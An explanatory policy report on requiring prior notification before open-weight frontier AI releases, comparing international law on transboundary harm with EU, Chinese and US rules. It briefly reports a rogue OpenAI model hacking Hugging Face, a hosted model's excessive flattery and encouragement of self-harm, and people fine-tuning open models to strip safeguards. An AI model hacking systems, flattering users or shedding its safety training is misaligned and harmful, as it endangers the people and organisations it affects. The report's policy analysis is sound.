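# Prior notification before releasing open-weight frontier AI models

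## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be taken back

Prior notification means telling a government or an international body about a planned activity before it happens. It does not in itself give the recipient the power to stop the activity. States have long expected it of one another for hazards that cross borders. Some people now want AI developers to give it before an open-weight release of a frontier model, in which a developer publishes the trained model for anyone, in any country, to download. Frontier models are general-purpose models whose capabilities are at or near the best that exist at the time. The case for notice starts from the fact that nobody can take back such a release. The strength of that case depends on exactly what the developer releases and what it keeps.

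### Weights, and who gets to hold them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, which end up storing whatever the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the finished weights can be copied as cheaply as any other file. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with that drive can run and alter the model without asking permission.

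Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people send requests through an app or through an API, an interface for other software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The American company Thinking Machines sells such a service. According to its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the host can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

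In a gated download, the developer sends the weights themselves, but only to people it has approved, such as vetted researchers. Each recipient gets a complete copy, so a single leak turns the arrangement into an open release.

In an open-weight release, anyone may download the model's weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A model is fully open source if the developer publishes all of these under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from aicentral, gives OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2, as an example. Journalists and companies often call both kinds of release "open source", which is mostly wrong. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to reproduce a model or check what went into it, but very little to whether a release can be reversed, because the weights alone are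 enough to run and change the model.

Licences don't change this much. A developer can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it. The paper concludes that what people can technically do with the weights is a more pressing concern than what the licence allows.

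### From the upload to the altered copy

Until the weights are public, the developer can still test the model, delay the release or cancel it. It can also widen access in steps and release the weights last, which is known as staged release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai offered broader access and an API, and then it released the weights. Z.ai wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so this account is partly the company's description of its own conduct. The practice may not be common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation of ten of the most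 downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, though it cautions that this doesn't prove the developers skipped the step.

The developer uploads the files to a hosting platform, a site where people download weights, such as Hugging Face or the Chinese ModelScope. It can then no longer refuse individual users. A hosted service can close the account of someone who asks for help with a weapon, but the developer can't do this when anyone can download the weights without an account. The developer can still take down its own page or replace the files with better ones, which will affect everyone who comes later.

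Once people have downloaded the weights, copies sit on machines in many countries, and the developer can neither recall them nor push a fix to all of them at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. A developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. A company that first ran the model as a service could see what people did with it and now has only a partial view, while a company that released the weights from the start never had that view, because a model running on somebody else's computer doesn't send usage records to the developer.

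People keep copies of the files or upload them to other sites, known as mirrors. A platform can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, since fewer of them will find a copy, but someone motivated will still find one. The developer cannot remove copies from other people's pages. Each platform decides whether to remove them, under the law of the country it operates in.

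Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file and lets it run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開* (Raymond, 2026) reported that volunteers had put compressed versions of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face soon after the original appeared. Compression weakens whatever protection a model's size gave, and the developer cannot prevent it. Some developers also build watermarks into a model so that others can trace output back to it, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which quantization, fine-tuning or merging with another model made such marks undetectable.

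A derivative model is made by altering published weights, and it is often uploaded by someone other than the original developer. Some people adapt models to small languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Others remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically for that purpose. Any filter the developer ships with the weights is also trivial to switch off. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes the safety training by accident.

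Tse and colleagues point out that removing the safeguards from a large model may take a professional team, but the team only has to do it once. It can then publish the result for people with no skill to download. An estimate of how hard the safeguards are to remove therefore applies only to the first person who tries. The developer's only control over this stage is its licence, and it may not learn that the derivative exists, because working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods.

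### Hosted models, and the limits of the claim

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

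Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, and according to aicentral every application built on them had to migrate or break. An organisation running open weights on its own machines can keep using them, and this permanence is a large part of what it wants, even though it worries regulators.

Developers who favour openness don't dispute that release is irreversible, and Thinking Machines says so outright. Tse and colleagues call it "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Waiting is therefore easier to undo than releasing, but everyone who would have used the model in the meantime goes without it.

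A release is irreversible only in the sense that copies cannot be recalled, and a copy is no use without hardware. Raymond estimates that running Kimi K3 at a practical speed requires a server with 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips, at a cost of 100 to 200 million yen. Tse and colleagues infer that for the largest models the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most other people will probably rent such a model from a cloud company, which can monitor its customers and refuse them service, so cloud companies will hold some of the control that the developer lost.

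The price of a server limits who can run an open-weight frontier model, but this limit can't be relied on for long. Meta says its Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, runs on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers, as reported in Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The price also does little to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

A developer can also keep publishing better versions, and many users will switch to them for the improvements. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot guarantee that users will switch. Nearly everyone has a reason to take a version that fixes a bug, but when a new version removes a dangerous capability, the people who wanted that capability have a reason to keep the old file.

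The fact that a release can't be undone doesn't show how harmful it is, since a weak model is as impossible to recall as a dangerous one. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, and for most releases that is probably small. Irreversibility is a reason to assess that risk before publishing the weights.

### Who publishes such models, and why

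The best open-weight models are near the frontier and, on most accounts, somewhat behind it. Chinese laboratories have led open-weight development for most of 2026: Moonshot AI with Kimi, Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with GLM. Reuters, in The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, described the best of their models in August as rivals to the top American systems. Moonshot's own benchmarks, which deserve some discount, put Kimi K3 close to the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models of that summer, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Outside China, Thinking Machines published Inkling in July and said it was not at the frontier. The French company Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and Meta has opened Muse Spark Open while keeping its more advanced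 Muse Wonder closed, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* recounts. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its first open weights since 2019, but keeps its leading models on its own servers, as Anthropic and Google do with theirs.

Open weights have substantial benefits, which people who want to restrict some releases generally acknowledge. They let a hospital use a model while keeping its records in the building. They also let researchers without a laboratory's budget study the internals of a strong model, and much of the evidence about weak safeguards came from such research. People can build for languages that no large company will support, and everyone is less dependent on a few suppliers. Cybersecurity defenders use open weights too. When a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face said it used a Chinese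 open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

### Five duties, from weakest to strongest

Developers have the most control over a model before they upload its weights, so any duty meant to reduce the risk of a release must take effect mainly before then. "Notice" can refer to several very different duties.

| Duty | What the developer has to do | What the other side can do |
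|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Say in public that a release is coming | Whatever any member of the public can do |
| Notification | Tell a particular government or international body before the release | Prepare, warn others, ask questions |
| Assessment | Study before publication what harm the weights could enable | Examine the findings, if the duty includes handing them over |
| Consultation | Discuss with those it has notified how to reduce the risk | Press for changes, without a veto |
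| Authorisation | Obtain a government's permission | Refuse, in which case the release may not go ahead |

It is already fairly normal for developers to announce an open-weight release in advance. Moonshot said on 16 July 2026 that the full weights of Kimi K3 would follow, and uploaded them on 27 July, so any government that saw the announcement had eleven days' notice. But an announcement isn't addressed to anyone, so no official has to read it, and the developer decides what goes into it. Notification fixes both problems because the developer must give a specified recipient a specified set of facts by a deadline.

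The table orders the duties by how much each demands, and a rule can include one without the ones above it. A company can assess its model thoroughly without telling any government. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, and it also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, to see what the weights could do without their safeguards. All of that could take place under a rule that required no notice. A notification without an assessment gives an official a name and a date but little to act on. Consultation needs some of both, because the company and the government must be in contact and have something to discuss.

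Authorisation is the only one of the five duties that lets the government decide whether the weights are published. The developer decides under the other four, even if it has to listen first. Drafting can easily obscure this difference. A rule labelled notification might set a waiting period between the notice and the publication of the weights, and let the government extend it as often as it likes. If the government never stops extending it, the government has refused permission, whatever the rule is called. It can refuse in the same way if the rule requires a consultation that only the government can declare finished. Someone reading a proposal should therefore check who can end the wait.

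Under any of the five, a state can fine a developer within its jurisdiction for skipping the notice or publishing despite a refusal. The fine may deter the next developer, but the released weights remain available.

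## What international law asks before a hazardous activity that crosses borders

A government can fine a developer on its own soil, but most of the people a release might harm live under other governments, which have no authority over that developer. Factories and dams near borders pose a similar problem, which international lawyers have long worked on. Their most complete procedure is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, writes down customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. It also proposes new rules.

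The articles are not a treaty, so each one binds a state only where it repeats a customary rule or a term of a treaty that the state has joined. Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the Commission's special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty that grew out of them.

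### The 2001 articles in procedural order

Most of the duties fall on the state of origin, the state where the activity takes place or that otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. Under Article 3, it must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other countries, or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government that made a proper effort has complied even if harm follows. Governments must match their effort to the hazard and keep up with changes in technology. The later articles specify what a proper effort includes.

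**Authorisation (Article 6).** Nobody may start the activity without the permission of the state of origin. The operator also needs permission for a major change to an approved activity, and for any change that would turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one. If the operator breaks the terms of the permission, the state can withdraw it.

**Assessment (Article 7).** The government must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad. The operator normally carries out the assessment, and the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate it and will take responsibility for the conclusions. Domestic law settles most of the contents, but the assessment must cover possible effects on people, property and the environment in other states, since those states can't otherwise judge the risk.

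**Notification (Article 8).** If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the assessment and the available technical information, including the raw data and its own analysis. It must wait up to six months for their replies before deciding on the permit, whereas Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 gave eleven days' notice.

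The wait in Article 8 works because the state of origin can withhold a permit while other states respond. A country whose law lets developers publish weights without permission could tell other governments about a release, but it couldn't make the developer wait for their answers. If it adopted the notification step without the authorisation step, it would need another way to delay the release.

**Consultation (Articles 9 and 10).** Any of the states involved can request consultations, and they agree at the start how long these will last. The talks must be genuine. The Commission quotes the tribunal in the Lake Lanoux case, which held in a dispute between France and Spain over river water that consultations must not be "mere formalities". If the talks fail, the state of origin can go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. The Commission denied the other states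 a veto, partly because a state acting in bad faith could otherwise block a project by refusing to agree.

In the talks, the states weigh the risk, and whether anyone could prevent or repair the harm, against the activity's social, economic and technical advantages. They also consider the cost of prevention, who is prepared to share it, and whether a less dangerous alternative exists. They look too at the standard the worried state applies to the same activity at home, so a government that lets its own developers publish anything they like would start the talks in a weak position.

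Under Article 14, the state of origin may withhold information that is vital to its national security, or that would expose industrial secrets or intellectual property. It must still share as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm. This exception would matter a good deal for AI, since a detailed report on how a model helps with weapons could help someone build a weapon.

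Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice can request it, but it must explain in writing why it believes the activity puts it at risk, and a vague worry isn't enough. The state of origin must then either give notice or explain why it need not. If that explanation doesn't satisfy the other state, the two consult, and the state of origin may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period meanwhile.

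### What courts and treaties have made binding

One part of this procedure, the environmental impact assessment, binds every state. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) recounts that in 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, over Argentina's strenuous objections, and that the mill had been running since November 2007 when the International Court of Justice ruled. Both governments accepted that an assessment was necessary, according to the Court's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), but the Court still stated the duty in general terms. It held that an assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource (passage reproduced by the Climate Litigation Database).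 The state has to make the assessment before the project goes ahead.

In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess by building a road along the San Juan River without properly assessing the effects on Nicaragua. It did not find that Costa Rica had breached its substantive environmental duties. A state can therefore break the law by failing to assess a project, even if nobody proves that the project did significant damage. Nicaragua had dredged the same river, and the Court found no breach of any environmental duty there because the dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. The Court also said that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant harm must notify the state in danger and consult it in good faith.

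The Espoo Convention (the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context) sets out the duty in more detail for its member states, and the International Law Commission reproduces its main requirements. A notice must describe the proposed activity and what is known about its effects abroad, explain what kind of decision the government may take, and set a reasonable time for a reply. The assessment must cover the alternatives, including doing nothing, state the assumptions behind its predictions, and identify gaps in knowledge. Stating assumptions and gaps would suit an AI evaluation, because its results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

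Espoo ties its assessment procedure to a list of activities, including oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that make enriched nuclear fuel. The Commission considered a list for its own articles but decided against one, partly because new technology would quickly make it outdated. Operators can check a list to see whether the rule applies to them. A general test of risk can cover new hazards, but people may disagree about whether it covers a particular one.

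### The closest precedent: modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers something more like a set of model weights than a pulp mill, which stays in one place. States adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, to protect biological diversity from living modified organisms, which are plants, animals or microbes with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. These organisms can reproduce after release, and if a modified plant establishes itself in the wild, nobody can count on collecting every seed.

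The Protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism that someone intends to release into the importing country's environment. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) gives these steps:

1. The exporting state notifies the importing state's authority in writing, or requires the exporter to do so. The notice describes the organism, the modification, the intended use and any habitats where it may persist or proliferate. It includes an existing risk assessment and reports the result of any notices to other states. The exporting state must make the exporter legally responsible for the accuracy of the information.
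2. The importing state acknowledges the notice within 90 days and says whether it looks complete. If it uses the Protocol's own decision procedure, it must also say by then whether the exporter needs its written consent, or may go ahead after at least 90 days if no written consent has followed.
3. The importing state ensures that someone assesses the risk. It can require the exporter to do the work and pay for it.
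4. Where written consent is necessary, the importing state decides within 270 days of receiving the notice. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, which stops the clock, or extend the deadline by a defined period. Unless it consents unconditionally, it has to give reasons.
5. The importing state can change its decision at any time if new scientific information appears, and must then tell earlier notifiers within 30 days. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review and must receive an answer within 90 days.

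Under the Protocol, the importing state's silence doesn't count as consent, even if it misses the deadline for acknowledgement or decision. Advance informed agreement is therefore authorisation by the receiving country. The Protocol also sets no limit on the number of extensions. Under the 2001 articles, by contrast, the state of origin can decide once six months have passed without a reply.

Some of the lesser rules carry over to AI better than the main procedure does. Advance informed agreement doesn't apply to organisms meant for contained use, which are kept in facilities that limit their contact with the outside world. Hosted models are in a roughly similar position. The assessor also has to compare the modified organism with its unmodified parent to judge how much danger the modification adds, which is close to assessing marginal risk. An exporter can ask for confidentiality, but not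 for its own name, the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

The Protocol has a different procedure for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process. A state that approves one for domestic use must inform all the parties within 15 days, through an information exchange called the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each country can then decide under its own law whether to allow imports.

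### Does a weights release fit?

#### Physical consequences

The 2001 articles cover only activities that may cause harm abroad "through their physical consequences". One could argue that this includes releasing open weights, because a model might help someone make a virus or shut down a hospital, and the resulting injuries would be physical. The Commission also said it adopted this limit to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, which a weights release doesn't obviously resemble.

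But under the commentary's stricter test, the activity itself must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality, as with fumes from a smelter. Any danger from model weights comes from the information in them, not from the disk that holds them, so the articles as written probably don't cover a release. The Commission said it set this limit to keep the subject manageable, though, and states that wanted a similar procedure for weights could define the hazard differently.

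#### Harm through someone else's choice

The Commission gives an example that is uncomfortably close to open weights. A state's stockpiling of weapons doesn't necessarily lead to their use in war, so the articles don't cover that use. They may cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because the explosives themselves create it.

Most of the feared harm from open weights is like the use of the weapons, because someone downloads the model, removes the safeguards and picks a target. An AI agent that does damage its user never intended, as a rogue OpenAI model did when it hacked Hugging Face, is more like the accidental explosion, although somebody has to start the agent. The comparison with modified organisms has the same weakness, because people have to pass on a model file, while a plant can spread its seed without anyone deciding that it should.

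An advocate of prior notification can reply that publishing a model is worse than stockpiling weapons, because the developer makes the model available to anyone and can foresee that some will misuse it. This is a good argument for requiring developers to assess deliberate misuse, including who could carry it out, but the weapons example makes it less convincing as a reading of the 2001 articles.

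#### A disputed probability

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely open weights are to cause a catastrophe. The 2001 articles allow for some of this uncertainty because they cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. They judge risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's optimism is not an excuse. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing state can act without scientific certainty, and assessors should not treat missing knowledge as proof of safety or of any particular level of risk.

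These rules are hard to apply to AI because properly informed observers disagree about its risks. The Commission excluded activities with only a very low probability of significant harm, and the Court ruled for Nicaragua on its dredging because it saw no significant risk. A government that agrees with its developers that open weights add little danger could sincerely conclude that it owes no notice to anyone. It may also want the companies it is judging to succeed. These precedents support an assessment where the risk is plausible but disputed, without presuming the result. Article 11 adds a check, because another government with its own evidence could demand that the first reconsider.

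#### Every country is potentially affected

The 2001 articles don't require the states to share a border, and one activity can put several states at risk. When information concerns a large number of states, the Commission suggests sharing it through an international organisation. Notifying every state is therefore feasible, but consulting them all is much harder. The Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states, and interests are easiest to weigh when one country gains and its neighbour bears the risk. With open weights, nearly every country both gains and bears risk. Some of the states notified would also be rivals of the notifying state, and might treat a warning about dangerous capabilities as a reason to get hold of the model.

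Cartagena's consent procedure fails for a different reason. A country can refuse a shipment of seed while its neighbours buy the same seed. If it blocks a platform that hosts an AI model, copies will remain available elsewhere, and an attacker abroad can still use the model against it. Its refusal would protect it only if the developer withheld the weights from everyone. Every government would then have a veto over every release, which goes far beyond what the Commission was willing to give even a neighbouring country. The Protocol's procedure for food and feed is a better precedent, with a single notice that goes to all the parties through a common channel.

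#### No inspection afterwards

Inspectors can visit a mill after it opens, and the government can close it if it breaks the terms of its permit. Under the Cartagena Protocol, if a shipment breaks an importing state's rules, that state can ask the state of origin to take the organism back or destroy it at its own expense. None of these remedies works for weights once people have copied them, so someone who rejects the analogy can fairly object that a large part of the legal machinery could not be applied.

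That objection is correct about the remedies, but it strengthens the case for the earlier steps. The Commission preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what people had before the harm. An assessment of model weights would also have to cover what others may do to them later. Article 6 requires new permission for a major change to an activity, but the state of origin can't impose this requirement on someone who fine-tunes the model in another country.

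The Cartagena Protocol also requires states to try to ensure that a modified organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle before it is put to its intended use. Staged release provides a similar period of observation for a model. Governments could also keep exchanging information after publication, so that if one learns of a new form of misuse, it could help others defend against it.

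### Due diligence in cyberspace and other routes

Due diligence also exists outside the 2001 articles, which cover only physical consequences. In the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The Court based the duty to warn ships of the mines on "elementary considerations of humanity". Applied to computer networks, due diligence would require a government to act if it knew that criminals were attacking a foreign hospital from servers on its territory. Governments disagree about whether it is a binding rule in this setting or only a standard of good conduct.

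This rule handles the choices of third parties better than the 2001 articles do, because it covers what other people do from a state's territory. But it doesn't fit a weights release very well. Publishing a file doesn't ordinarily violate another state's rights. Any later attack may come from a third country, in which case the duty to stop it falls mainly on that country's government. The "knowingly" requirement is also hard to meet. The mines were in a particular strait where ships were passing, while a developer's government will often know only that someone, somewhere, might misuse the model.

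The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 is closer in one respect, because a private builder supplied the means and someone else did the damage. A British shipyard had built a vessel that the Confederacy used against American shipping during the Civil War. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal leaned towards the broad standard of diligence that the United States proposed. It also criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend insufficient laws. A government today could hardly defend itself by saying it had never passed an AI law. But Britain had special duties as a neutral in a war, and a warship has a more obvious purpose than a general-purpose model.

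Together, these cases plausibly support a narrow duty to warn. If a government's own tests show that a model about to be published can break into a particular system that foreign hospitals use, the government knows of a specific danger, and its silence would be hard to justify. A general belief that frontier models are risky is a much weaker basis for a duty to warn.

Human rights law is another possible basis for a duty to notify. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states' positive duty to protect life extends to threats from AI, and that a state can be responsible for a threat that arises on its territory and endangers people elsewhere. It draws on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted such responsibility for environmental damage. The extension to AI is a scholarly argument. Even if courts accepted it, a general duty to protect life wouldn't settle whether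 a government must notify anyone, how early, or with what information.

Some lawyers focus on what happens after the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove fault, as well as compensation funds and shared insurance for AI harm that crosses borders. A developer who expected to pay for harm might be more careful before releasing a model. But money is a poor remedy for a disaster, and these schemes don't give other governments time to prepare for one.

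### Whether any existing duty applies

No international treaty or established customary rule clearly requires a state to notify other states before a developer under its jurisdiction publishes a model's weights. The duty in *Pulp Mills* grew out of industrial projects and environmental harm, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover weights. Existing due diligence law may require a government to warn other states about a specific danger it knows of, though even this is open to dispute. That law doesn't create a routine notification procedure for frontier releases.

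States can still use the older law as a template. It supports a process in which the state of origin sees an assessment before the developer publishes the weights, notifies other states through a shared channel, gives them a limited time to reply, and discusses precautions with them without giving them a veto. It also offers a sensible way to describe the danger while protecting secrets. It gives much less support to requiring every receiving country's consent. Any version would need domestic law that requires developers to tell their own government about a release first, because a government can't notify others of a release it doesn't know about.

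## Notice rules in force and proposed

The European Union's AI rules start from the computing power used in training, China's from services offered to the public, and the American federal government's from cyberattacks. Legislators and officials mostly did not have the release of model weights in mind when they wrote their rules, so for each rule a developer has to work out whether publishing weights triggers it and whether notice is due before the files are public.

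| Rule | What the developer does | Kind of duty | Due before the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Tells the European Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk condition | Notification | Usually, because training triggers it |
| EU Code of Practice | Sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, if it has signed | Assessment, handed over | By release day, with some room for delay |
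| US executive order, June 2026 | May give the government early access | Voluntary assessment by the government | Yes, but officials reportedly left open models out |
| California SB 53 | Publishes a report on the model | Public announcement, plus assessment for large developers | The same day is early enough |
| China's generative AI measures | Files with the internet regulator and assesses security | Close to authorisation in practice | Before a public service opens; less clear for weights alone |
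| US encryption rule | Emails two agencies the location of certain source code | Notification | By the time of publication; doesn't cover AI models |

### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the criterion for systemic risk or it becomes clear that it will. The notice must include evidence that the criterion is or will be met. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission may accept or reject. If the developer does not notify the Commission,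 the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk.

The notice period therefore starts with training, regardless of the release date. Companies reserve chips for a large training run long in advance, so they normally know before it ends that they will cross the threshold. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, makes this point and adds that early notice is especially important for models a developer plans to release as open source, because complying with the Act may be harder after release.

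However, a recital explains a law without creating duties, and Article 52 doesn't require the developer to say whether or when it will publish the weights. The Commission could receive a valid notice in March and learn only from a blog post in September that the model is available to download. A developer that takes the recital seriously would include its release plan in the notice. Article 52 also doesn't require the Commission to share any information with governments outside the EU, although the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

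The Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and it never covered the Article 52 notice. Developers of open frontier models therefore have almost all the same duties as developers of closed ones. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense after publication, but it matters in the months before, when a thief could take away the developer's choice about whether to publish.

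These duties also apply to developers outside Europe who put a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download there. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A recall order for an open-weight model could remove the weights only from the developer's own page.

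The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, sets out the risk assessment and precautions, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. They give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put the model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to fifteen business days late if it sends an interim version first. If the model's weights are open, a report delivered on the day of the upload gives officials a risk assessment but no prior notice, and a late report reaches them after copies of the weights have spread.

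According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. They also cite a report that Mistral had committed to the Code. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still give the Article 52 notice and show by other means that it meets the rest of the Act.

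### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator examines chatbots before they open to the public, so filing a chatbot works much like seeking authorisation for it.

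It is less clear whether the measures cover uploading weights. Özcan and colleagues write that they apply to open and closed models alike, but the text regulates services, and a file on a foreign platform isn't obviously a service to the mainland public. Most large Chinese laboratories will probably have filed anyway, because they also run chatbots in China. But the authorities learn rather little from the filing about what a hostile user could do with the weights. The measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and Özcan and colleagues found less emphasis on testing for the unexpected behaviour of advanced models. China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The first two versions were guidance and imposed no filing duty.

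Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the Chinese government already has the regulatory power to limit open releases. Because it hasn't done so, he infers that officials haven't been worried enough to impose limits.

The Chinese government may be reconsidering its position on open models. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. The scope was still under discussion, the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Webster writes that either of two signs would show a change, laboratories closing their best models after previously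 opening them or open models appearing with restrictions that the government required. The first sign is ambiguous because Alibaba had already kept its top model proprietary for what look like business reasons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing theirs.

If Beijing did act, it would decide whether to authorise a release, and early enough to affect it. But nothing in the reported talks suggests that other governments would hear about a release in advance, and the aim of limiting foreign access suggests that national advantage is at least as much a motive as safety.

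### The American starting point

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models and led to a 2024 report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The report no longer guides policy, but later debate has mostly stayed within the options it laid out.

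The NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that time, and too little to rule out restrictions permanently. NTIA's *Recommendations* advise the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crosses one. They also advise it to define which models need testing before their weights become widely available, publish the results as far as possible, and track the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. Closed models therefore give officials some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, even if developers don't notify them.

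A companion chapter, NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, considers stronger measures, including mandatory staged release and government approval before publication. It lists the expected harms to research and competition. It also notes that if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them too, the risk remains whatever the United States does.

The rule now in place is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials had already been moving in this direction. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process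 with these steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
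4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order sets up a government assessment with some consultation. Every step is voluntary, so a company that ignores the order breaks no rule. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for publishing a model.

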